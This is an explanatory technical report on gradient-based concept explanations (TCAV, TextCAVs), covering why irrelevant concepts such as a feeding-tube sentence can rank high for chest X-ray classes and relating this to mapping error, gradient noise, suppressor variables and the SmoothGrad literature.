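# Why gradient-based concept explanations contain irrelevant concepts: unexpected features, errors in mapping between models, and noisy gradients

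## How a text concept gets a gradient score, and three reasons it may look wrong

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "zebra" or "enlarged heart". Today's classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a picture got its label. Some explanation methods mark the pixels that mattered most. Others, called concept explanations, describe in words what the network responded to, such as stripes, orange plumage, or fluid at the base of a lung.

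Many concept explanations use gradients, which measure how fast a model's output changes when something inside the model changes slightly. A method can use gradients to score thousands of phrases and rank them by how strongly the output responds to each. The top-ranked phrases mostly look sensible, but they tend to include some that seem unrelated to the class, even when the model classifies well. It is hard to tell whether these phrases indicate a problem in the model, a problem in the explanation, or no problem at all.

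### Features, logits and gradients

A network processes a picture in layers. Each layer represents the picture as a list of numbers, called features, which you can think of as a point in a space with one dimension per number. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last list before the output has 2,048 numbers. The network uses these to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

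Write $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $a$ for the features. The gradient $\nabla z_k$ has one entry per feature, giving how fast the logit rises as that feature alone increases. A concept will usually involve many features at once, so the useful quantity is the rate of change along some direction $v$ through the feature space. This is the directional derivative, and it equals the dot product of the gradient and $v$ (multiply entry by entry, then add up):

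$$\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{z_k(a + \epsilon v) - z_k(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla z_k(a) \cdot v$$

Suppose the gradient over three features is (2, −1, 0) and the direction $v$ is (1, 1, 5). Their dot product is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so adding 0.01$v$ to the features raises the logit by about 0.01. The third feature changes the most along $v$ but contributes nothing to the dot product, because its gradient is zero.

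Any concept that one can turn into a direction therefore gets a score. Finding the direction is the hard part.

### Concept vectors from example images

The most common method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). To find the concept vector for "striped", an analyst runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and records the features at one layer. Thirty pictures from a search engine were enough for some of the paper's experiments. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side. Its dot product with the gradient of the "zebra" logit is the sensitivity score for one picture, and TCAV reports the share of zebra pictures for which this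 score is positive.

The recipe always returns a vector, even if the "concept" pictures are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues guarded against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keeping only concepts whose TCAV scores differed reliably from 0.5. They also assumed that a concept corresponds to a straight direction in the feature space. In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) argue that this assumption does not hold in general, and that fitting a straight line to a curved concept gives inaccurate scores.

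A more practical difficulty is that every new concept needs its own set of images, and in medicine someone with clinical training has to label them. This makes it slow to test even one concept and impractical to test five thousand.

### Replacing the pictures with text

Vision-language models offer a way around this. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, the best known of these models. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Its training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of $N$ pairs, then adjusts both networks so that the vectors of the $N$ matching pairs become more similar and those of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched pairs become less similar.

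After training, CLIP places a picture and a fitting description close together in one shared space, so it can classify a picture by embedding the class names and picking the one nearest the picture. This method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

CLIP can produce a vector for "striped" without needing any striped pictures. But that vector is in CLIP's space, and the model being explained, the target model, has a different space, with a different number of dimensions and no shared meaning between the coordinates. Earlier work trained a linear layer to map a classifier's features into CLIP's space, mostly to classify with text. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) instead maps CLIP's text vectors into the target model's space.

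They train two linear feature mappings. The first, $h$, converts the vision-language model's features into the target model's, and the second, $g$, converts them back. Only $h$ plays a part in the finished explanation; $g$ is there to help train it. For images the training is straightforward. Every image can go through both models, which yields a matched pair: $a$ from the target model and $u$ from the vision-language model. The reconstruction loss penalises each mapping for missing the other half of the pair:

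$$\lVert h(u) - a \rVert^2 + \lVert g(a) - u \rVert^2$$

For text there is no such pair. An X-ray classifier cannot process a sentence, so nothing exists for $h$ to aim at when its input is a text embedding $t$. The cycle loss stands in for the missing target by asking that a round trip end where it began:

$$\lVert h(g(a)) - a \rVert + \lVert g(h(u)) - u \rVert + \lVert g(h(t)) - t \rVert$$

Only the last term uses text in training, and it is a fairly weak constraint. If $h$ maps a sentence to the wrong point in the target model's space and $g$ maps it back, this term does not penalize the error. How $h$ maps text therefore depends heavily on what it learned from images, and on whether text and images are similar enough in the shared space for that mapping to work on text too.

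Once training is over, a concept vector costs one pass through the text network and one matrix multiplication. With $t_c$ for the embedding of concept $c$,

$$v_c = h(t_c), \qquad S_{c,k} = \nabla z_k \cdot v_c$$

where $S_{c,k}$ is the sensitivity score of class $k$ for concept $c$. The explanation for a class is the list of all candidate phrases in order of this score.

Computing the score would generally still require pictures of the class, because the gradient depends on the point in feature space where it is taken. Nicolson and colleagues avoid this by working at the last feature layer. A classifier like ResNet-50 computes its logits from that layer's features $a$ with a linear function, $z_k = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where $w_k$ is the row of weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $w_k$ for every picture, so the score is $w_k \cdot h(t_c)$,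 the dot product of the stored weights and the converted phrase. In practice they feed the network an array of zeros to make the software return the gradient, but any other input would give the same result.

Because every picture yields the same score, TextCAVs gives one list per class and cannot explain a single prediction. A TCAV-style share of positive scores could only be 0 or 1, which is too coarse to rank concepts, so TextCAVs has to rank them by the size of the score. This makes the length of the concept vector matter. Kim and colleagues fix the length at 1, but the published TextCAVs formula uses $h(t_c)$ without rescaling it, so a phrase with a long vector can outrank one whose direction suits the class better. Bai and colleagues constructed a small network in which the choice of scaling swaps the order of two concepts, but they found that it made little difference on real networks.

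In his doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) advises users of concept vectors to test several layers, but concedes that TextCAVs uses only one, which may also add noise.

### A feeding tube at the top of the list

The rankings look good on photographs. Nicolson and colleagues had a language model write candidate phrases for the ImageNet classes and scored them against a standard ResNet-50. The top ten for "orangutan" included howler monkey, macaque and gibbon, and the top ten for "cellphone" included MP3 player and walkman.

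The results for chest X-rays were less clear. The target model was a ResNet-50 that the researchers had trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' written reports. The model had five labels: atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, fluid around the lungs, and "No Finding". The text embeddings came from BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and the concepts were 5,000 random sentences from the reports.

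For an enlarged heart, the second sentence on the list was "Heart size continues to be mildly enlarged", which is relevant. For atelectasis, or a collapsed lung, the first was "Nasogastric tube extends below the hemidiaphragm and out of view." That sentence is about the position of a tube that runs through the nose into the stomach, not about a collapsed lung. Three of the next four sentences do mention atelectasis, so the ranking is far from random.

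The researchers measured this by labelling the top 50 sentences for each class as related to it or not. The concept relevance score is the share that is related, and it was 0.56 for atelectasis and 1.00 for fluid around the lungs. Poor classification doesn't seem to explain every low score. The model detected atelectasis least well of all the conditions, but it was good at "No Finding", which still scored only 0.74 and had a sentence about a fractured wire in the breastbone among its top five.

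Nicolson and colleagues name three possible causes, and in their conclusion tie each to a different part of the calculation.

The target model may be using unexpected features. Tubes and pacemakers are easy to see on an X-ray, and a separate model that the researchers trained to detect them did so easily. If patients with feeding tubes have collapsed lungs more often than other patients, a tube helps predict a collapsed lung, and training that rewards only correct labels doesn't discourage the model from using it. In that case, the sentence correctly ranks at the top.

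Or the conversion between the two models, $h$, may be inaccurate. Then the vector labeled "nasogastric tube" represents a different concept in the target model, and the score is correct for that concept rather than for the tube. The tube sentence in the example also contains the word "hemidiaphragm" (one half of the diaphragm, the muscle beneath the lungs), and the fourth sentence on the same list describes a raised hemidiaphragm, so the vector may have more to do with the lower edge of the lung than with any tube.

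The third possible reason is noise in the gradient, meaning variation that does not reflect how the model treats realistic inputs. The slides from the workshop talk cite SmoothGrad, a method for cleaning up pixel-level gradient maps. This applies only loosely to TextCAVs, because the gradient at the last feature layer is the same row of weights for every image and so cannot vary between images. Any noise would have to be in the weights themselves, for instance as values left over from training, along directions in which real X-rays hardly vary.

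Nicolson and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which of the three reasons explains why the tube ranked first, writing that "it is difficult to ascertain which of these is the cause". They add that a tool can be useful even if it is noisy, and support this with a second model that they had deliberately trained to depend on such devices.

The word "noise" is a little misleading, though. The workshop slides by Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) list all three causes under "Sources of noise", but mark the first, unexpected features, with "This is what we want to measure!" That seems right, because if the X-ray model does rely on feeding tubes, the odd sentence at the top of the list is the most valuable one, and filtering it out as noise would discard the finding.

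### Plausible and faithful explanations

A radiologist who calls the tube sentence irrelevant is talking about lungs, and the sentence may still describe the model accurately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. The tube sentence is implausible but may be faithful. A sentence about an opaque patch at the base of the lung would be plausible for atelectasis, but could be unfaithful if a faulty mapping had put it on the list.

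Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether explanations help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the classifier and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was false. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, so researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task.

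By this standard, the concept relevance score measures plausibility. A score of 0.56 for atelectasis means that 22 of the top 50 sentences looked unrelated to a human reader, and the score would be the same whether the model relied on odd features or the mapping was poor. Even a perfect 1.00 doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. Nicolson seems to have become more careful about this. The workshop paper concludes from the good-looking ImageNet lists that the method can produce "reliable" explanations, but the thesis replaces "reliable" with "plausible" in the same sentence.

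In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) warn that people favour explanation methods whose output matches their expectations over methods that may reflect the network's behaviour more closely. A gradient score at least depends on the target model, whereas similarity between a text and a picture shows only that the text fits the picture. For this reason, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) treat the same kind of score as a proxy for faithfulness in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*.

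### Sensitivity and use

The gradient score can only be a proxy, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a feature. Most readers of the list want to know how much the feature contributed to the output, which a gradient doesn't measure.

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how an input's gradient differs from its contribution. A model predicts capital in ten years from two investments as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the second investment is almost ten times as important to someone deciding where to put the next dollar. If the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, however, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the final sum and the second only 10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of an additional dollar, while the contribution measures how much of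 the final sum comes from each investment.

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that is entirely responsible for the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the output is 1 entirely because of $x$, but the gradient is zero because a small change in $x$ doesn't change the output.

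This second failure cannot arise between the last feature layer and the logits, because the mapping between them is linear. The method does not account for flattening in earlier layers. The investment problem, however, applies fully to TextCAVs. The score $w_k \cdot v_c$ has no term for how far the features of real pictures lie along the concept's direction, just as the gradient in the example has no term for how much money was invested.

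TCAV has a related limitation because it counts only the signs of the scores. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) points out that "grass" and "dimples" could therefore get identical values for the class "golf ball" even if one contributes far more to the prediction. Its method instead averages the gradient along a path from all-zero features to the picture's actual features and multiplies by the distance travelled. The resulting amounts add up to the change in the logit, so they measure contribution, but the method again requires pictures.

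In the feeding tube example, even a perfect mapping and a noiseless gradient would show only that moving an X-ray's features in the tube direction raises the logit for atelectasis. If tubes are rare, or if the features barely move when a tube is present, this sensitivity might rarely affect the model's predictions.

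## How the three causes combine in one score

Real mappings and real gradients contain errors, so the score of the tube sentence reflects those errors as well as the X-ray model's behavior. Writing the score as a sum shows that all three causes can contribute at once, and that two of them multiply each other. Nicolson and colleagues list the causes as alternatives. The decomposition below is original to this report and takes one line of algebra.

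### Four terms

Split the gradient into a stable part $w$, which describes how the model treats realistic X-rays, and noise $n$. Split the vector that the mapping produces for a sentence into the true direction of the concept, $v$, and the mapping error, $e$. The score is then

$$(w + n)\cdot(v + e) = w\cdot v + w\cdot e + n\cdot v + n\cdot e$$

The term $w\cdot v$ is the model's true sensitivity to the concept. If it is large for a concept that no radiologist would connect with the class, the model has an unexpected feature. The term $w\cdot e$ comes from mapping error alone, and $n\cdot v$ from gradient noise alone. The term $n\cdot e$ depends on both errors, so it is zero if either the mapping or the gradient is perfect.

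Suppose the feature space has three axes. Features move along the first axis when an X-ray shows a sign of the disease, and along the second when it shows a support device such as a tube. The features of real X-rays never vary along the third axis. The model relies mainly on the disease sign and slightly on devices, so $w = (1, 0.1, 0)$. Its gradient also has a leftover weight on the third axis, $n = (0, 0, 0.8)$, which never affects how the model compares two real X-rays. The tube sentence should map to $v = (0, 1, 0)$, but the mapping adds an error $e = (0.3, 0, 0.5)$.

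| Term | Cause | Value for the tube sentence |
|---|---|---|
| $w\cdot v$ | the model's real use of devices | 0.1 |
| $w\cdot e$ | mapping error | 0.3 |
| $n\cdot v$ | gradient noise | 0 |
| $n\cdot e$ | mapping error and gradient noise together | 0.4 |
| Total | | 0.8 |

The computed score is eight times the true one. A sentence about the disease sign, with the vector (0.7, 0, 0) and no mapping error, correctly scores 0.7 but still ranks below the tube.

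There may be no single answer to how much of the excess comes from the mapping. A perfect mapping alone would lower the tube's score from 0.8 to 0.1, and a noiseless gradient alone would lower it to 0.4. These reductions of 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 1.1, which is more than the total excess of 0.7, because both include $n\cdot e$. How much a better mapping lowers the score therefore depends on how noisy the gradient is.

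A mapping can send a sentence along an axis where real X-rays never vary, because the reconstruction loss only trains $h$ on directions in which image embeddings vary. In directions where only sentences vary, $h$ can keep its random starting values or take any values that satisfy the cycle loss.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) isolates $w\cdot e$ using a two-dimensional classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept whose true direction is (1, 1). Their dot product is zero, so the original classifier is insensitive to the concept. The researchers then found a concept vector in the usual TCAV way, by training a linear classifier to separate examples with the concept from examples without it. Such a classifier tilts its vector away from noisy directions in the data because this separates the examples better. The tilted vector gave a nonzero score, which changed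 as the researchers rotated the noise. Subtracting the average features of the examples without the concept from those of the examples with it instead gave a score of zero at every angle.

When a concept vector comes from images, part of $e$ is random, because it depends on which images the analyst picked. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of the vector falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random comparison images, so four times as many images should halve the typical error. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat the model as fixed and the concept vector as random, which amounts to setting $n$ to zero. They point out that the TCAV score can still be unstable however many images are used, because it counts signs, and even a tiny error determines the sign when the true sensitivity is near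 zero. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function that gives about one half for sensitivities near zero.

TextCAVs doesn't count signs, so it avoids this instability. But its errors don't average out, because the same sentence passed through the same mapping always gives the same wrong vector.

### Why the score cannot identify its cause

A different model, with $w = (0.4, 0.8, 0)$, does rely on devices. With no noise in the gradient and no error in the mapping, the tube sentence again scores 0.8. Here the score reflects a real dependence that a hospital would want to know about, whereas in the first model it was mostly an artefact. An analyst cannot distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

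Comparing several scores doesn't help identify the errors in general, though it would here, because the disease sentence falls from 0.7 to 0.28. In the first model, the analyst can see the whole gradient, (1, 0.1, 0.8), and the whole vector for the tube sentence, (0.3, 1, 0.5), but can't tell which parts are errors. The numbers would be exactly the same if the model truly responded to all three axes in these proportions and tubes truly moved the features by (0.3, 1, 0.5). Even with a list of 5,000 sentences, the scores would still be consistent with the gradient and every vector being correct.

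The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as how features vary across real X-rays, how they shift when a tube is present, or how the result differs when the calculation is repeated with one part changed.

The split also depends on how "noise" is defined. The gradient in TextCAVs doesn't vary between images, so if "noise" means only such variation, $n$ is zero and the leftover 0.8 belongs to $w$. Then $w\cdot e$ becomes 0.7, and all the blame falls on the mapping. Neither definition is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes a similar point about methods that divide a prediction among its input features. It argues that their results have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind the method, and that researchers should therefore report those assumptions with the results.

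Errors can also hide a concept that the model depends on. For the model that relies on devices, a mapping error of (−0.5, −0.5, 0) in the tube sentence makes $w\cdot e$ equal to −0.6 and lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2, which would probably keep the sentence off the list. A list without tubes is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores tubes.

Ranking makes all this worse, because it selects for errors. The 50 sentences that Nicolson and colleagues labelled for each class were the top 1%. A sentence can get there through a high true sensitivity, a large positive error, or some of each. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_e$. The expected share of error in a given score is then

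$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The share is a fifth if errors spread half as widely as true values, and a half if they spread equally widely. Real errors surely don't follow this model exactly, but the direction of the effect is hard to avoid. Errors at the top of the list are larger and more often positive than those of a typical sentence, so an average error over all sentences understates the problem for the top sentences, which are the ones people look at.

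### Errors that leave the order intact

Not every mapping error matters for a ranking. An error perpendicular to the gradient changes no score at all. An error shared by all sentences changes every score by the same amount. If $b$ is the shared part of the error and $r_c$ the part specific to concept $c$, then with $G = w + n$ for the computed gradient,

$$S_c = G\cdot v_c + G\cdot b + G\cdot r_c$$

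The middle term is the same for every sentence, so it cannot change their order. In the numerical example, suppose the 0.5 on the unused axis were common to all texts. The disease sentence would then have the vector (0.7, 0, 0.5) and a score of 1.1, which puts it back above the tube at 0.8.

Vision-language models seem to produce an error of this kind. In CLIP's shared space, images and texts occupy separate regions, and the distance between them is called the modality gap. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) trace the gap to the start of training, when the images form one tight cluster and the texts another. They prove that, under certain conditions, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them, then matches images to texts in all other directions and leaves the gap in place. As a result, every text differs from its image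 by the same vector, which is perpendicular to the directions in which images and texts vary.

A linear mapping turns a constant gap in CLIP's space into a constant offset in the target model's space. Because images never vary along the gap, training on images does little to determine how $h$ maps it. The offset could therefore be large, but it would not change the ranking.

It is less clear how constant the gap is in practice. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) reports that its size hardly varies between matching pairs, but the measurements are distances and cosine similarities, and two gaps of equal size can point in different directions. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) describes a correction that shifts the average text onto the average image, but also rescales each dimension, because images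 and texts spread by different amounts, and then adds random noise to cover the remaining difference. A difference in spread moves some sentences further than others, so it can change their order. Even a remainder that is small compared with the gap may be large compared with the differences between two radiology sentences, which determine the ranking.

An offset shared by only some concepts can also move them up or down as a group. Nicolson may have found an example when he built concept vectors from images of skin lesions. The vectors for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" should have pointed in opposite directions, but each was more similar to the other than to any other concept. He suspects this happened because both used the same comparison images, which showed no such structures, and he concluded that the vectors did not represent their labels. An error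 shared by both vectors would not change which of the two scores higher, but it could raise both above an unrelated concept.

A fully shared offset still moves the zero point, so a positive score no longer means that the concept raises the logit. Because each class has its own gradient, the offset also differs between classes, so one cannot safely compare a sentence's score for atelectasis with its score for an enlarged heart.

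Once the concept vectors are rescaled to length 1, an offset shared by all of them can change their ranking. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) and two concepts have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), both of length 1. They score 0.8 and 0.6. Adding the offset (0, 2) to both vectors gives (0.8, 2.6) and (0.6, 1.2), and the raw scores stay the same because the offset is perpendicular to the gradient. After rescaling, however, the scores are about 0.29 and 0.45, which reverses the order. Anyone who rescales should therefore subtract the average text vector first, to remove the shared offset.

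### How long should a concept vector be?

TextCAVs doesn't rescale its vectors, so a concept's score depends partly on the length of its mapped vector. That length may mostly reflect which directions $h$ happens to stretch. CLIP compares images and texts by the angle between their vectors, so its training doesn't tie a text vector's length to how much the concept changes a picture. Keeping the length would be justified if the mapped vector were exactly the shift that a tube causes in the features. Because the last layer is linear, the vector's dot product with the class weights would then be exactly the change in the logit, and a concept that shifts the features further should get a higher score.

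Fixing the vector length at 1 can also rank concepts in the wrong order, as a small network from Bai and colleagues shows. Its output is $0.1x_0 + x_1$, so a concept equal to $x_1$ matters ten times as much as one equal to $x_0$. A hidden layer stores $x_0$ at a hundredth of its size. At that layer, unit-length vectors reverse the order, giving $x_0$ a score of 10 and $x_1$ a score of 1. Dividing each vector by its squared length gives the correct rates, 0.1 and 1. That formula assumes the vector describes how a concept's value changes with the features. A TextCAV is meant to be a direction in which features move, so the formula doesn't directly apply. A simple precaution is to rank the sentences with and without rescaling, and to be wary of any whose rank changes a lot.

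### Features that cancel noise in other features

Even if the gradient and the mapping are both perfect, a model can give a large weight to a feature that has no relation to the class. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. One contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$. The other contains only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. The best classifier computes $x_1 - x_2 = s$, so its weights are (1, −1), and the heartbeat channel's weight is as large as that of the channel with the signal. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it improves predictions by removing noise from another variable, without predicting anything itself.

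A suppressor can even get the largest weight. In another example from the same paper, the first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second 0.04. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so combining them improves the correlation. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Ranking the channels by weight would therefore put the almost uninformative one first.

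Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, solved the two-feature case exactly. If the noise in the informative feature has standard deviation $s_1$, the suppressor has $s_2$, and their correlation is $c$, the optimal weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

Any nonzero correlation thus gives the suppressor some weight.

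This could plausibly happen in medical images. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting and objects covering part of the picture may be suppressors. If a tube hides part of a collapsed lung, a model might give tubes a positive weight to compensate for the hidden area. "Nasogastric tube" could then rank high for atelectasis even if tubes were equally common in patients with and without it.

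*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates two meanings of importance: influence on the model's decision, which a suppressor has, and a statistical relation to the thing the model predicts, which it lacks. The suppressor's weight is not gradient noise, since it improves predictions on realistic inputs, and a model trained again on similar data should learn it again. It fits better under unexpected features. Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors are more cautious, and think that such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature at all. In the heartbeat example, the weight is there to keep the output from depending on the heartbeat.

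The difference matters when debugging a model. If a model predicts atelectasis (collapsed lung) from tubes because sick patients have more tubes, it may fail in a hospital with different practices. If it uses tubes to correct for a hidden part of the lung, removing the feature would make it less accurate. The gradient doesn't distinguish the two cases, but the labels can help. If tubes are no more common with atelectasis than without it, the model cannot be using them as a simple predictor.

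Concept vectors complicate this because a concept rarely changes only one feature. In the example with weights (1, 2), when the second channel rises by 1, the first falls by 2 on average. The realistic direction is therefore (−2, 1), which scores −2 + 2 = 0, so with a perfect concept vector the suppressor would drop out of the ranking. TextCAVs learns its mapping from real images, so it may capture some of these joint changes, but the score is zero only if the two large contributions cancel exactly. If the mapping returns (−1.5, 1) instead, the score is 0.5, all of it from $w\cdot e$. The concept then appears in the ranking because of a mapping error, even though the model does give weight to the suppressor.

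## Mathematical accounts of noise in gradients

Splitting the gradient into a stable part $w$ and noise $n$ assumes that an analyst can say what counts as noise. Researchers have mostly debated this for gradients with respect to pixels. The gradient of a logit with respect to the input image has one entry per pixel value, so one can draw it as an image, called a saliency map. In a saliency map for "gazelle", some bright pixels roughly follow the animal, but many others are scattered with no visible pattern.

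*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives two possible explanations for the scattered pixels in such a map. The pixels may really be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is faithful and the network relies on unexpected features. Or the raw gradient may be a poor proxy for importance. The paper notes that nobody can tell in advance which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to the feeding tube at the top of the atelectasis list.

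### Averaging away sharp fluctuations

Smilkov and colleagues favour the second reading, and suspect that the derivative changes sharply over tiny distances. A function of one variable shows how this can happen:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x)$$

The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of a straight line with slope 1. Its derivative, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, oscillates between −9 and 11 with a period of about 0.006. The derivative at a single point is therefore a poor estimate of the line's slope.

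To look for the same behaviour in a real network, Smilkov and colleagues changed a picture in small steps into another that looked the same to a person. The network classified every picture along the way correctly, but its derivatives with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed a lot, even relative to the largest entry of the gradient. Because this example covers only one pixel in one picture, it illustrates the idea rather than testing it.

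Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the picture many times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

For the wiggly line, the expected average is $1 + 10\,e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x)$. With $\sigma = 0.005$ this is within 0.0001 of 1, so the method recovers the slope visible on the graph. For photographs, noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. The researchers judged the maps by eye, which tests plausibility. They concede that the sharpening could have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

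What the average measures is clearer from a theorem by Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. With enough samples, SmoothGrad equals

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(x', f(x'))$$

where $x'$ is a noisy copy of the picture and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise. These are the slopes of the best straight-line fit to the model's outputs around the picture. SmoothGrad therefore measures how the output changes over a neighbourhood whose size the analyst picks.

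Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the smoothed gradient cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the picture changes, and that this limit gets stricter as $\sigma$ grows. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, had concluded the opposite, that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". In one dimension their formula is

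$$\hat M(x) \approx f'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8} f^{(5)}(x) + \dots$$

and they find no smoothing term in it. But this series is exactly what one gets by smoothing $f'$ with a bell curve and expanding the result around a point, so their conclusion looks mistaken. The formula is still useful, because it shows that SmoothGrad can differ from the raw gradient only if the model has nonzero third or higher derivatives.

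*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines a companion method, VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. Seo and colleagues show that this variance depends only on higher derivatives, not on the gradient itself. For the wiggly line, the variance is about 50, and it would still be about 50 if the underlying slope were 100 instead of 1. So VarGrad indicates how unstable the gradient is near a picture, but it doesn't directly measure how much a pixel matters.

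Averaging can also add errors. Random noise pushes some pixel values outside their fixed range, where the model has never had an input. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range samples as a second source of noise and reports that they made up as much as 12.6% of samples in a simple experiment.

### Where the fluctuations come from

The usual suspect is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the output, and at each ReLU it applies the rule

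$$R_i^{(l)} = \mathbb 1\big(a_i^{(l)} > 0\big)\, R_i^{(l+1)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of unit $i$ in layer $l$, $R$ is the gradient computed so far, and the factor $\mathbb 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. When a unit's input crosses zero, this factor switches between 0 and 1, so the gradient jumps even though the network's output changes continuously.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked out how these jumps build up with depth. One can write the gradient as a sum over all paths through the network on which every unit is active. Suppose that each input activates half the units in a layer and that two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Then a path that is active for the first input is also active for the second with probability ½ per layer. If $L$ layers lie between a unit and the output, the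 correlation between the unit's gradients for the two inputs is

$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

With ten layers this is already below 0.001. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the effect on networks that take one number and return one number, computing the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With a single hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradients at nearby inputs had little relation to each other.

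In residual networks such as ResNet-50, connections that skip layers greatly slow the decay. With the usual normalization, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt L$, so it is still about 0.1 after 100 layers.

All of this holds for untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this and expect shattering to decrease during training, but later papers often omit the qualification. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) attributes the noise in gradient maps to shattering, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as a cause along with excessive curvature. These explanations may well be correct for trained networks, but the $1/2^L$ theorem doesn't prove them.

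Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, explain the noise without assuming that gradients fluctuate. They argue that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass. If a patch of background produces a positive input to some ReLU in every layer, those ReLUs are active, and the backward pass gives the patch a nonzero gradient. If this is right, noise should appear even in parts of a picture that contain no information about the class.

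They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by covering the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels. The patch couldn't help with classification and hardly affected test accuracy, but the saliency maps were still nonzero there.

Kim, Seo and colleagues take this as evidence that saliency maps can be untruthful, which seems too strong. A nonzero gradient means that the output would change if the patch changed slightly, and this was true of their network even though the patch was irrelevant to the task. The map accurately showed how the output would respond to a tiny change, though it was a poor guide to which pixels were useful.

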